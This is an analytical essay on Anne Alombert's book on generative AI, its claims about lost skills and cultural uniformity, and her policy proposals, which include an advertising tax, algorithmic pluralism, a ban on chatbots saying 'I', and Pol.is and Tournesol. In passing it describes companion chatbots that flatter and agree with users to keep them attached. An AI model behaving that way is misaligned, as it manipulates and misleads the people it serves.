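# Anne Alombert's "De la bêtise artificielle" and its political program for digital technology

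## The book and how its argument is built

*De la bêtise artificielle. Pour une politique des technologies numériques* ("On Artificial Stupidity: For a Politics of Digital Technologies") is a short book by the French philosopher Anne Alombert, published in 2025 by Allia in Paris. It is about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound from statistical patterns learned from large amounts of data. Alombert argues that these systems, as a few large companies now deploy them, erode people's mental skills and flood the culture with meaningless material, and that a different politics of technology could change this.

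The book was probably published in October 2025. Écritures numériques' *Dialogue on Anne Alombert's Book with Marcello Vitali-Rosati* (2026), a notice for a bookshop event in March 2026, gives "October 2026", which must be a mistake for 2025. The book is short. The last page Mathieu Bietlot quotes in *Une autre IA est-elle possible ?* (2026), an analysis for the Belgian cooperative Smart, is page 135, which is apparently close to the end.

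Alombert teaches at Université Paris 8. From 2021 to 2025 she sat on the Conseil national du numérique, a body that advised the French government on digital questions, and one of the rules she defends for social networks originated in work done there. Her thinking draws mostly on Gilbert Simondon, who wanted philosophers to study how machines work inside instead of judging them by their results, and on Bernard Stiegler, with whom she worked on the collective book *Bifurquer* (2020). Her academic CV, Université Paris 8's *Anne Alombert*, lists among her books scholarly studies of both men and an economic work with Gaël Giraud, *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* (2024). The book closest to *De la bêtise artificielle* is *Schizophrénie numérique* (Allia, 2023). Alombert had already used the title phrase in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, in a magazine article asking whether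 the chatbot was intelligence or artificial stupidity. *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2026), a more academic companion to the book, followed in January 2026 and gathered essays by some twenty contributors.

### What "bêtise" means

In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), Henri Verdier and the entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine question Alombert about *De la bêtise artificielle*. She compares asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent to asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. The question has no answer because the words do not apply to algorithms. The book's title is therefore easy to misread as calling machines stupid.

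Alombert uses *bêtise*, or stupidity, to describe the condition that the systems bring about. She defines it as "une perte collective de sens", a collective loss of meaning, rather than a defect in somebody's intellect. In the book's epigraph, Gilles Deleuze writes that texts and images overrun us, and that stupidity is never mute or blind. Alombert says she worried in 2022 that machines able to produce unlimited text and pictures would drown out whatever was worth reading. She now points to "AI slop", the generated filler on music platforms and in the inboxes of scientific journals.

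That gloss is narrower than her own use of the word. In the same answer she also counts the destruction of mental capacities as *bêtise*, which happens to individuals. Either problem can occur without the other. A society could fill up with worthless text while its members still wrote well, or its members could forget how to write while good editors kept the public record in order. A laboratory experiment on writers is evidence about the loss of capacities, and a survey of online content is evidence about the spread of worthless text, but the book moves rather freely between the two.

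The title is also a polemical choice. Lemoine remarked that the book's opening is far more nuanced than its cover and asked why Alombert had gone straight for the poison. She answered that she wanted to push back against sales talk in which every social problem already has its product: conversational agents for the lonely, chatbots for schools short of teachers, companion robots for understaffed care homes. She distrusts the name "artificial intelligence" for a similar reason. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert (2025) complained that it implies that devices have mental powers.

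### Socrates on writing

The book starts from a scene in Plato's *Phaedrus* in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers writing to a king as a remedy for forgetfulness. The king replies that people who rely on marks outside themselves will stop exercising their memory. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, Greek for both remedy and poison, which Jacques Derrida suggested translating as "drug". Stiegler extended the idea to every recording technique, from the alphabet through radio and television to data and algorithms.

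In *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*, an article from the July before the book, Alombert (2025) argued that people cannot think or maintain relationships without artificial supports for memory, so they cannot do without them. But these supports can always let the mind atrophy, above all when they belong to private companies that put their finances first. Alombert therefore cannot object that a machine does something foreign to human thought. She told Verdier and Lemoine that intelligence has been artificial since the first worked flints. In *La bêtise artificielle*, the notice for a talk that autumn, Alombert (2025) likewise refused to oppose humans and machines as two separate entities and proposed to study how they change together.

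Alombert uses *pharmakon* to mean that a product's functions and business model determine much of its effect before anybody decides how often to use it, whereas Lemoine took the word to mean that everything depends on the dose. One example from her July article is the endlessly scrolling feed. The user can put the phone down, but the feed's designers made that hard on purpose.

Alombert calls the poisonous outcome proletarianisation. Marx described workers whose skill passes into the machine; Stiegler widened the term to any knowledge that people hand over to a device and cannot take back in. The last condition is important because a mathematician who writes down a proof also puts knowledge outside the head, but can learn it again from the page. Somebody who has a chatbot write a difficult letter gets the letter but no practice in writing one. In the article, Alombert calls this a proletarianisation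 of expression. The software produces a probable sequence of signs where the person, with their own memories and imagination, might have produced an unlikely one.

She does not think every delegation ends this way. In the 2026 conversation, she said that pupils who have learned to count on their fingers and set out multiplications by hand can use a calculator sensibly, and that people should likewise learn to write and argue with a pencil before they write prompts. What happens to a skill after years of disuse also matters, and on this point the book relies on a much-discussed MIT experiment with ChatGPT users.

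### The diagnosis, up to page 100

The page references in Bietlot's analysis show the order of most of the book, and Lemoine's remarks show what it opens with. The positions given here for the passages on distrust and on companion chatbots are guesses.

According to Lemoine, the first page calls AI a major technological fork in the road. On pages 24 to 26, Alombert turns to the labour and content the systems use. She writes of a "new globalised digital proletariat", the people who train the models and clean up their output. Smart estimates that there are tens of millions of them, mostly in poor countries, doing repetitive and sometimes traumatic work, such as identifying hateful content, for very low pay. She then borrows the phrase "extractive artificial intelligences" from Jean Cattan and Célia Zolynski, two specialists in digital law. Companies collect encyclopedia articles, journalism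 and digitised books without paying for them, and sell the systems' output.

Alombert compares this with mining, arguing that data centres use up metals, water and electricity, and training uses up culture. The comparison is loose because copying an encyclopedia doesn't use it up, but the supply of people willing to keep writing it can run out. She defended this version of the argument to Verdier and Lemoine, complaining that the companies pay nothing towards renewing what they take.

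On pages 52 and 53, Alombert argues that the loss of skill also threatens technology itself. Contemporary innovations, she writes, help to destroy the knowledge that made them possible. In Bietlot's account of the argument, people who delegate writing, memorising, summarising and arguing gradually lose these abilities, and because most learning depends on them, including in mathematics and computing, the habit erodes the competence needed to build the next machines. The argument also assumes that machines cannot do that work themselves, and Smart reports that Alombert is unconvinced that AI could make still more intelligent machines without human thought. A reader who expects AI to do its own research will accept the first steps and reject the conclusion, though the people who lost these abilities would still be harmed.

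Bietlot and Lemoine both single out a sentence on page 91, where Alombert argues that the real danger is the elimination of "singularités idiomatiques", not the technological singularity, the imagined moment when machine intelligence escapes its makers' control. By idiomatic singularities she means whatever is distinctive in the way a person or group expresses itself. She explained the mechanism to Lemoine, who had asked how predicting a word differs from predicting a thunderstorm. Forecasters do not cause the storm, she answered, but a phone that predicts the next word also writes it, and a user who accepts the suggestion makes the prediction come true.

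Such predictions work well on crowds. One can confidently predict that 99 people in 100 will get up and go to work, but not that a particular man, after a particular nightmare, will stay at home and change his life. For Alombert, culture develops through exceptions, such as a new style of painting, a new theorem or a new way of playing football. If prediction nudges everyone towards the usual, fewer exceptions appear. The problem gets worse once models train on text generated by other models, an effect now known as model collapse, on which the book cites a *Nature* article.

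Alombert overstated one step of her argument when she said that algorithms always predict what is most probable. Chatbots commonly draw at random among likely continuations, and their makers train them further to move them away from the raw average of the web. Whether people who write with chatbots end up sounding alike has to be measured, because it does not follow from the use of probabilities.

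### Distrust, and a teddy bear in reverse

Alombert distinguishes disinformation from distrust (*défiance*), two problems that public debate tends to conflate. Disinformation, the more familiar of the two, occurs when somebody believes a fabricated video of a politician. Distrust sets in when the same person, having learned how convincing fabrications are, dismisses a genuine recording. Verdier gave the example of a court where video no longer counts as evidence because somebody will always call it fake.

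The reasoning resembles Kant's on lying, as Alombert acknowledged. If everybody lied, nobody would believe anything, and lying would stop working. Similarly, people who no longer believe anything cannot be fooled, but they cannot inform one another either. The usual countermeasures address only disinformation. Lessons in spotting fakes may make people less gullible but also more suspicious of everything else, so Alombert asks how people could rebuild trust in what they read and see online. Her case, like Kant's, is an extreme. People who no longer believe an anonymous clip may still believe a newspaper or a neighbour.

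Her other distinction comes from the English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who used the term "transitional object" for something, such as a blanket or teddy bear, that helps a baby cope with separation from its mother. Separation matters because people can only have a relationship with someone distinct from themselves. Alombert calls companion chatbots "anti-transitional objects" because she thinks they return the user to a state of fusion in which nothing resists. A friend asked for advice after a quarrel with a partner may be busy, may misunderstand or may say that the partner had a point, and dealing with this takes patience and tact. A chatbot is available at any hour, needs nothing in return and tends to agree. In the book she adds an argument from the legal historian and psychoanalyst Pierre Legendre that people learn to reflect on themselves by recognising their image in a mirror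 as an image. The user of a companion chatbot, she argues, takes a reflection for somebody else, as Narcissus did.

A teddy bear is also available at any hour and requires nothing in return, so lack of friction cannot be what distinguishes it from a machine companion. A more likely difference is how the attachment ends. Winnicott's child slowly loses interest in the bear, and nobody profits from preventing that, whereas a company that sells a companion does. Alombert spoke to Verdier and Lemoine of an "economy of attachment" that succeeds the economy of attention on social networks. On this reading, the problem is less talking to a machine than the seller's interest in keeping the conversation going.

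### The turn from diagnosis to politics

Up to this point a reader could take the book for a case against the machines. On pages 101 and 102 Alombert denies that it is one. Digital technologies as such, she writes, do not cause the proletarianisation of expression, cultural uniformity and industrial disinformation. The cause is "leur appropriation exclusive par des entreprises quasi monopolistiques", their exclusive appropriation by near-monopolies that develop them for disruption and automation. Rejecting the technologies would mean leaving them to the most powerful. (Her list of harms may also follow the order of the preceding chapters, given that lost skills come up on page 52 and uniformity on page 91. Disinformation would then fall somewhere in the nineties.)

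The whole political program depends on the claim that the damage comes from who owns the algorithms and what the owners want. If so, governments can tax, regulate and ban, and other people can build something different. There would be little to propose except abstaining from algorithms if they did the damage by their nature.

Alombert does not believe that handing ChatGPT over to a public foundation would fix it, although the claim, taken literally, implies that it would. When Lemoine asked her whether AI could exist under an entirely different regime, she said that other algorithmic technologies could, but not generative AI as we know it. Smart also reports her view that research on AI in the general interest should leave generative systems aside, because they are harmful and because competing with the giants is futile. She seems to think that owners choose a business model, that the business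 model shapes what the product does, and that what the product does causes the harm. She told Lemoine that functions, economic models and political ideologies all have to change.

This is more plausible than the sentence on page 101, and it makes the politics harder. Some of the harms she describes, such as those from a companion designed to keep its user attached, plainly depend on the owner's interests. Others depend on them much less. For example, a chatbot that writes a student's essay deprives the student of the same practice whether a company or a ministry pays for the servers.

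After the turn, Alombert gives counter-examples. On page 110 she quotes Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, on Pol.is, a tool for deliberation among large groups. On page 124 Alombert writes that digital systems that strengthen local solidarity already exist, including Bip Pop, which connects volunteers with people who need help. Her best-known example is Wikipedia. Even one such system is enough to support the claim about ownership, provided it leaves its users more capable than before, because it shows that digital technology need not have the effects she has described.

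On pages 128 and 129, Alombert returns to labour, this time in Marx's terms. She writes that living labour, the activity of people at work, is being turned into fixed capital, the machinery an employer owns, rather than humans being replaced by machines. An insurance clerk, for example, may know from experience which angry letters call for a telephone call. If the insurer cuts the job into steps and trains a system on thousands of the clerk's old files, a standard procedure owned by the insurer replaces that judgement, though the clerk may stay on to check the output. Alombert thus shifts attention from the number of jobs to the ownership of know-how. The number of jobs still matters, and in the 2026 conversation she spoke of protecting people who will no longer have work.

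On page 134 Alombert declines to be for or against "artificial intelligence", arguing that only a binary program would put the problem that way. On the next page she says the task is to reconcile the calculations of algorithms with the singular forms of knowledge on which political and cultural life depend. She still takes positions on particular systems, and according to Smart, she wants some of them banned.

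## Taxes, bans and rules for platforms and chatbots

At the end of his analysis for Smart, Bietlot reports that Alombert suggests economic sanctions on the "oligarchy" of algorithms and a ban on certain systems. He doesn't say which sanctions or systems, and he gives no page number, though he gives one for most of what he takes from the book. He may have had in mind positions she takes in her other work, but this is only a guess. In 2024 she wanted governments to penalise "extractive" business models, apparently those that make money from users' data and attention, and in 2026 she argued against chatbots that say "I", especially when adolescents use them.

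Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation or deception, or by exploiting weaknesses such as young age, if significant harm is likely. A regulator has to show the harm case by case. But Alombert objects to the design of a chatbot that says "I", whether or not it harms a particular user.

The rest of Alombert's restrictive program is easier to specify, mostly from sources other than *De la bêtise artificielle*. The collective fund comes from her 2024 book with Gaël Giraud, and the rules for social networks come from her years at the Conseil national du numérique. She proposed the rules for chatbots and a tax on advertising in the conversation she and colleagues published in June 2026.

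### A fund and a tax

In *Le capital que je ne suis pas*, Alombert and Giraud describe a logic of capital that first took over common natural resources and now turns to human knowledge. They raised the possibility that the large generative AI companies should pay into a democratically managed common fund. The fund is meant to answer the complaint that AI companies take the culture's texts and pay nothing towards new ones. It would finance good content, platforms on which users create or select it, and algorithms that serve the public.

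Alombert prefers a common fund because paying every author separately would be complicated. Hundreds of people may have edited a Wikipedia article, many of them under pseudonyms, so paying each one a royalty would be impractical, but the fund could give the encyclopedia a grant. A novelist whose books were used as training data might get nothing from such a fund. In the 2026 conversation, Alombert did not give a rate or explain who would vote on the spending. Who votes matters because publishers and Wikipedia editors would presumably spend the money differently.

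European law has nothing equivalent. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training material. Those duties may help a publisher negotiate or sue, but they don't oblige anyone to pay for new work.

Alombert takes her other economic measure, a tax on digital advertising, from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, at first counting only revenue from the United States. Subscription income would be exempt. They chose to tax revenue rather than profits because multinationals can easily move profits to low-tax countries.

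The tax is meant to change how platforms make money rather than to raise revenue. Platforms funded by advertising need people to stay, and outrage and envy keep them there, so Acemoglu and Johnson want to push companies towards subscriptions. For the same reason, they see little use in breaking up Meta if Facebook and Instagram would then sell advertisements separately. The economist Paul Romer, who wants smaller companies, would leave the first $5 billion of advertising revenue untaxed. Acemoglu and Johnson set a much lower threshold because small networks can do the same damage.

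Suppose a platform takes $10 billion a year from American advertisers and spends $6 billion on running the service, for a profit of $4 billion. The tax takes half of $9.5 billion, or $4.75 billion, and leaves a loss of $750 million. If the platform could earn $7 billion from subscriptions at the same cost, it would make a profit of $1 billion, so the tax would give it a reason to switch that it didn't have before. A 50% tax on advertising profits would not have this effect, because it would leave $2 billion, still twice the profit from subscriptions. Acemoglu and Johnson cite expected advertising revenue of $138 billion for Meta in 2024, on which the tax would come to $68.75 billion if it applied worldwide.

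France has taxed large digital companies' revenue since 2019, at a rate that was initially 3%, which is enough to raise some money but far too little to change a business model. The final report of the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on news and information that President Macron launched in 2023, recommended a new levy on digital advertising, with the proceeds redistributed to news producers. Such a levy can fund them only if platforms keep selling advertising. Alombert hopes that Acemoglu's tax would both make platforms change and compensate for the damage they do, but the more they changed, the less money the tax would raise for compensation.

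Companies would also try to pass the tax on to their customers. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, raised a similar objection to a much smaller tax in Maryland, of 2.5% to 10%, arguing that cheap digital advertising saves the state's businesses and consumers $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year. In France, Amazon raised its fees for sellers after the 2019 tax, and Google later added a surcharge to advertisements shown there. For Acemoglu and Johnson, this isn't entirely a failure, because higher prices should reduce the number of advertisements. But businesses that rely on those advertisements, such as a bakery that finds its customers on Instagram, would be paying for a problem they didn't cause.

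Users would also pay, once their free services started to charge. Alombert herself complained in 2026 that not everybody can afford the best version of ChatGPT. Subscriptions also would not prevent the harm that worries her most in chatbots. A company that sells a companion chatbot for a monthly fee profits from keeping users attached, and it would owe nothing under this tax. Acemoglu and Johnson designed the tax for social media feeds, which it suits much better than chatbots.

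### Letting users choose the algorithm

Algorithmic pluralism is the most developed of Alombert's measures. *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024), a note for the Conseil, responds to proposals to ration people's internet data and ban smartphones in some public places. Alombert thought it odd to restrict citizens before restricting the platforms.

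Facebook and TikTok store posts and also decide which ones each user sees, using criteria they keep largely secret. Alombert would require them to let outside groups help make that selection. A newspaper, a university, a political party or a group of jazz musicians could rate videos and posts by its own criteria, which it would have to make public, and offer a recommendation algorithm based on those ratings. Users would choose an algorithm in the settings, and the network would show them posts in the order it produced. Alombert compares this to choosing between *Le Figaro*, a conservative newspaper, and *L'Humanité*, a communist one, or alternating between them. TikTok could still offer its own algorithm and would remain responsible for removing illegal content.

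Social networks avoid the legal duties of publishers by presenting themselves as neutral hosts. Alombert also argues that if they are neutral hosts, they should not impose an editorial line through their algorithms. This argument would not apply to a network that accepted a publisher's duties, though perhaps no network would want to accept them.

The idea is older than her note. The Conseil national du numérique's *Concurrence et régulation des plateformes* (2020) was a case study of how social networks might interoperate. In May 2022 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) mentioned letting users choose outside providers to rank content. Alombert, the economist Joëlle Toledano and Jean Cattan, the Conseil's secretary general, then gave evidence to the États généraux, and the Conseil national du numérique's *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024) followed from that hearing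 in February 2024.

In September the steering committee made "effective pluralism of algorithms" its eleventh proposal. Two weeks later *Le Monde* published an appeal, which appears in English in AI Forensics' *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* (2024). Alombert signed it, as did the heads of Radio France, Arte France and the telecoms regulator Arcep. Cattan's co-author on his book about social networks testified to the parliamentary inquiry into TikTok, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, and Alombert says the inquiry's report adopted the proposal.

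Alombert also lists two related proposals, unbundling and vertical interoperability, which overlap with algorithmic pluralism. Unbundling would give other organisations a legal right to perform functions that a network now keeps together, such as recommendation, moderation, storage and messaging. Maria Luisa Stasi of the free-speech organisation Article 19 has argued for it. Vertical interoperability is the technical connection that such a right requires. For example, it could let a newspaper's program read and sort the posts on Facebook. (Horizontal interoperability would let somebody on Mastodon reply to a friend on Facebook.) The result for users would be algorithmic pluralism.

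Alombert's model for access to social networks is telecoms, where France made France Télécom open the copper lines into people's homes to competitors, despite the company's resistance. She accepts that social networks may deserve payment for access, as telephone companies do, but wants regulators to help keep the price affordable for small organisations.

The report on Vie publique sets out stages of reform that would require different degrees of legal change. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Most seemed to have complied by offering a chronological feed, which the committee expected very few people to adopt. It wanted networks to offer more settings, as Bluesky does by letting users build and share feeds. If the networks refused, people could install browser extensions that add other recommendations,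 such as the one from the association Tournesol. These would need no new law, provided the platforms' terms of use allowed them.

The committee thought that allowing outside software to sit between the network and the user would require an amendment to the EU's Digital Markets Act to extend the duty of interoperability to social networks, and that full unbundling would have to be written explicitly into the same act. It wanted France to work towards this at the act's review in May 2026. In the meantime, the European Commission could treat a choice of algorithms as one way for platforms to reduce the "systemic risks" that the DSA makes them assess. In June 2026, Alombert still described algorithmic pluralism as a proposal.

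It is unclear whether people would use the choice. The committee noted that decentralised networks already exist and that most users have stayed on the big ones, so it concluded that the choice has to be available inside the big ones. People could then choose without leaving their friends behind, but that wouldn't make a university's selection as compelling as a feed that TikTok has spent years refining. Someone who scrolls to unwind may try the university's selection for an evening and then go back to TikTok's. I suspect that the default algorithm would matter more than the number of options, and Alombert's note does not propose a default.

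Alombert foresees that newcomers might build algorithms as toxic as the old ones, and in the same passage she asks governments for economic sanctions on extractive models and support for recommendation systems that serve the public interest. Her comparison with newspapers raises another difficulty, because she complains that feeds enclose people in bubbles, and someone who reads only *L'Humanité* is in one too. She answers that this reader at least knows who made the selection and reads it accordingly.

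Privacy seems to me the harder problem. An outside program that sorts a user's feed may have to see all of it, including posts that friends meant only for their friends. Alombert cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a consultancy working for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign obtained the Facebook data of 87 million people through an outside app that Facebook had allowed. A law that opened the networks to outside recommenders would therefore need strict limits on what they may see and keep. The committee left the technical conditions for later work.

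### Chatbots that say "I"

In the 2026 conversation, Verdier brought up the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wants to require robots to talk like robots. Alombert agreed and said that chatbots should avoid the first person singular. She argued that because speakers use "I" to refer to themselves, the word makes a program look self-aware. If a chatbot then tells its user "I am not a human", the disclaimer comes too late to correct that impression. People already tend to see objects as persons, and companies exploit this to get users to confide in the product and grow attached to it.

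Alombert proposes to extend the DSA's ban on dark patterns, interfaces that mislead or manipulate users, to chatbots and to count a chatbot's use of "I" as a misleading feature. The extension is necessary because the ban covers online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and a chatbot that talks with users privately doesn't obviously qualify. The AI Act instead requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This duty is due to apply from August 2026. Alombert thinks that such a notice fails because users can know they are talking to software and still respond to it as if it were a person.

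Alombert cited no experiment showing that people grow less attached to a chatbot that avoids "I". The rule would still allow other things that can make a chatbot seem like a person, such as a human-sounding voice, flattery, a name and a memory for the user's troubles.

The rule would also need exceptions, because a chatbot has to write "I" when a user asks it to draft a letter to a landlord or dialogue for a novel.

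Alombert's other two rules extend to chatbots demands that campaigners first made of social networks. Chatbots should give access to their sources by default, because an answer without them supplies ready-made thought and cuts short the user's own research. A chatbot that has searched the web can list the pages it found, but one that answers from its training usually cannot trace a sentence to particular texts, so in practice the rule would push companies to make their chatbots look things up. The AI Act requires a summary of training material, but this covers the model as a whole and doesn't give the user a source for any particular answer.

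She also wants a right to settings, including how the chatbot talks. This is in tension with the ban on "I", since some adults would choose a companion that says it. Making impersonal language the default, or keeping the ban only for minors, could reconcile the two, but Alombert did not say which rule should take priority. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, which would be a natural place to settle the question.

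### Side effects and alignment

Pharmaceutical companies have to study a medicine's side effects before they sell it widely, and Alombert asked why digital companies don't. She thinks commercial social networks show the harm of skipping this step. If the comparison were applied strictly, a company would have to give a new chatbot to some volunteers and not to others, measure what happens to both groups, and show the results to an authority that can keep the product off the market.

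EU law contains weaker versions of this. The DSA makes very large platforms assess risks, including those to users' mental well-being, before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models evaluate them for systemic risks. In both cases the company does much of the assessing. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a speaker compared the DSA's arrangement to asking Monsanto to assess the health risks of its own weedkiller, glyphosate.

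But unlike a drug, a chatbot may change several times a year after its trial, and a loss of writing skill might take longer than that to appear. A trial could detect quick effects, such as worse sleep or weekly increases in hours of use. To detect slower effects, a regulator would have to allow the product's release in stages and keep monitoring it, which falls short of what Alombert asks for.

The comparison with medicines was part of Alombert's reply to Verdier, who had mentioned Anthropic's "constitutional AI" as an example of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on chosen values. (He took the constitution to be that of the United States, but it is a set of principles the company wrote for its models.) Alombert did not object to aligning models, but she asked who had agreed on the values. She did not think it moral to give adolescents systems that say "I", which they don't understand,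 to capture their attention, feelings and data or target them with advertising, even if the model perfectly followed what its maker regards as moral values. She thought people should first discuss whether to offer adolescents such a service at all and, if so, with what safeguards. She considered it more urgent to align industrial development with ecological and democratic needs.

These questions are less separate than Alombert suggests. A chatbot's suitability for a fourteen-year-old depends partly on whether it flatters users and whether it refers distressed users to another person, and training can change both. But even a company that trains its model well has decided by itself that fourteen-year-olds should have a chatbot, and Alombert wants that to be a public decision.

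## Contributory platforms and small models as the alternative

Alombert argues that generative AI is designed to do people's interpreting and writing for them. She wants engineers to build technologies that connect people and strengthen their abilities instead, a change she calls a move from replacement to contribution. *De la bêtise artificielle* gives five examples of such technologies: Wikipedia, Pol.is, Tournesol, Bip Pop and Entourage.

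The idea comes from Stiegler. In her February 2025 article, Alombert calls such technologies contributory, because users help make what they use, and hermeneutic, because they leave room for interpretation and disagreement. The algorithm calculates from judgements that people supply, and people then debate the results.

She also wants citizens to help design the tools. In an interview in En Question's *La résistance, germe de l'espérance ?* (2023), she proposed that teachers, students, researchers and engineers work out together what each school subject needs, since a tool that is useful for geography may be useless for philosophy. She said it is better to do nothing than to only replace teachers with screens.

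### Why better habits would not be enough

Alombert blames a product's functions for much of the harm, so she does not expect sensible use to be enough. Careful TikTok viewers can watch less, but they cannot make the app rank videos by reliability. That would require a different ranking program, and a company that sells attention to advertisers has little reason to write one if reliable videos hold attention less well. She therefore wants functions, business models and political aims to change together.

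In the conversation that Alombert and colleagues published in June 2026, Verdier said that many French students load their course notes into a chatbot and have it coach them for exams. Alombert agreed that teachers should encourage this. But these students are practising with the same commercial product that writes other students' essays, so habits matter more than her argument allows. Design still matters, because a chatbot that writes essays on request makes it easy for students to avoid the work.

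### How Pol.is finds agreement

Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren created Pol.is after Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring, to help large groups work together. Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) describes how it works and analyses 119 consultations that used it. The organiser starts by writing some short statements, typically about 23. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone. Audrey Tang told MIT Technology Review that without a reply button "people stop wasting time on the divisive statements".

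The software then maps people by how they voted, placing those with similar votes close together, and divides them into two to five groups. Finally, it looks for statements likely to win approval in every group, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls "group informed consensus".

Suppose 100 people discuss the street outside a school, and Pol.is sorts them by their votes into a group of 80, mostly parents, and a group of 20, mostly shopkeepers. "Close the street to cars" gets support from 76 people in the first group and 2 in the second. "Close it for half an hour when school starts and ends" gets support from 56 and 15. By a plain count, full closure leads 78 to 71. Pol.is instead multiplies the share of support in one group by the share in the other, so full closure scores 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095, and the half-hour closure scores 0.70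 × 0.75, or 0.525. (The actual formula also adjusts for statements with few votes.) A participant who wants a statement to rank first therefore has to persuade both groups.

Pol.is is best known for its use in Taiwan. After the Sunflower Movement protests of 2014, the government asked a community of civic-minded programmers for a way to listen to the public on a large scale. The result was vTaiwan, which combines Pol.is with meetings. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Pol.is, reports more than 200,000 participants since 2014.

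In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan took up the regulation of Uber. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants over four weeks. *Independent Research* (2022), a student project that cites the Pol.is report, reports 4,844 participants and 51,258 votes on 197 statements, but says the software placed only 1,275 people in a group. The software normally leaves out anybody with fewer than seven votes, so most of the others probably left after casting few or no votes.

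One statement, that the government should make the taxi industry improve until its service matched Uber's, won 95% support across the groups, according to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a page of notes on the case. The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August, which the organisers streamed live. The conflict continued, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines. It returned two months later with licensed car-rental firms as partners.

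### What Pol.is leaves out

The groups that Pol.is reports are partly a product of the software. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the Uber consultation, found that the algorithm sorted people into supporters and opponents of Uber, although their comments were more nuanced. Pol.is cannot report fewer than two groups, even if everyone broadly agrees. It also builds each new grouping on the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 consultations from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of them.

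Few participants vote on every statement, so the software has to estimate opinion from incomplete records. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, calls this a fundamental challenge for all such platforms. The way the software chooses which statements to show makes the problem worse. When Pol.is picks what to show next, the formula it adopted in 2018 gives a statement that all ten voters accept 121 times the weight of an equally distinctive one that all ten reject. (A bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026.) Some of the agreement that Pol.is finds may therefore come from showing people statements they are likely to accept.

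Other methods can summarise the same votes. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a method based on the theory of fair voting.

*Conversation Networks* (2025) considers the meetings before and after vTaiwan's online vote just as vital as the vote itself, because they supply good statements and turn the points of agreement into policy. Before vTaiwan's December 2024 workshop on AI regulation, Pol.is had identified five opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a method in which the organisers take the most divisive statements from the online stage and have people discuss them face to face. This fits Alombert's definition well, since the calculation gives people something to debate.

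It is less clear that Pol.is strengthens its participants' skills. In Gelauff's data, the typical first visit lasts about four minutes, few people come back, and only 15.8% of participants write a statement. Those who do may learn to phrase a proposal that opponents can accept. For the rest, Pol.is is closer to a short opinion poll, which can help a society make decisions but gives its members little practice in expressing themselves.

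### How Tournesol turns comparisons into recommendations

Tournesol, an association led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, asks volunteers which online videos deserve a wider audience. They judge videos on criteria such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the subject. In her 2024 note, Alombert described Tournesol as proof that recommendation need not depend on clicks, since a video with few views can be recommended widely if its viewers rate it highly.

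Contributors compare two videos at a time, which is easier than giving each one a mark out of a hundred. *Tournesol* (2021), the project's founding paper, assumes that each contributor has a hidden score for every video, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely the contributor is to prefer the higher-scoring video. If the gap is *t*, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. The software finds the scores that best explain the comparisons each contributor made. If someone prefers a documentary to a lecture, and the lecture to a rant, the software will score the documentary well above the rant even if they never compared the two.

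This is related to the Elo system for rating chess players, as *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) explains. The simplest version counts only wins and losses, so it can't use a contributor's judgment that two videos are equally good. Finer ratings carry more information, and the 2023 paper develops the theory for using them. Tournesol then combines the personal scores into one score for each video and recommends the videos with the highest scores. A browser extension shows the recommendations and scores on YouTube.

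Alombert wrote that the people who rate videos have no obvious interest in capturing attention. This is too generous, because a video maker or a political campaign benefits from a high score and could recruit supporters or create fake accounts to get one. Tournesol is also tiny beside YouTube, whose users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute. Volunteers can pick out good videos on subjects they care about, but they can rank only a small fraction of the videos on YouTube. And if most volunteers share similar tastes, the "public utility" scores will reflect those tastes.

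### Wikipedia, Bip Pop and Entourage

Wikipedia is the strongest of the five examples. Its articles come out of arguments between editors under public rules, and Alombert thinks readers trust them for that reason. Anybody can correct an article, so the knowledge in it can change. She acknowledges that the encyclopedia has many problems. Its editors still practise the skills she fears people will lose (finding sources, summarising them and answering objections), although most readers never edit.

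Entourage connects isolated people with volunteers, and Bip Pop does the same for people who need help. Both apps rely on volunteers to provide the care, so they are useless where nobody is willing to help. They are alternatives to companion chatbots, though volunteers are seldom available late at night.

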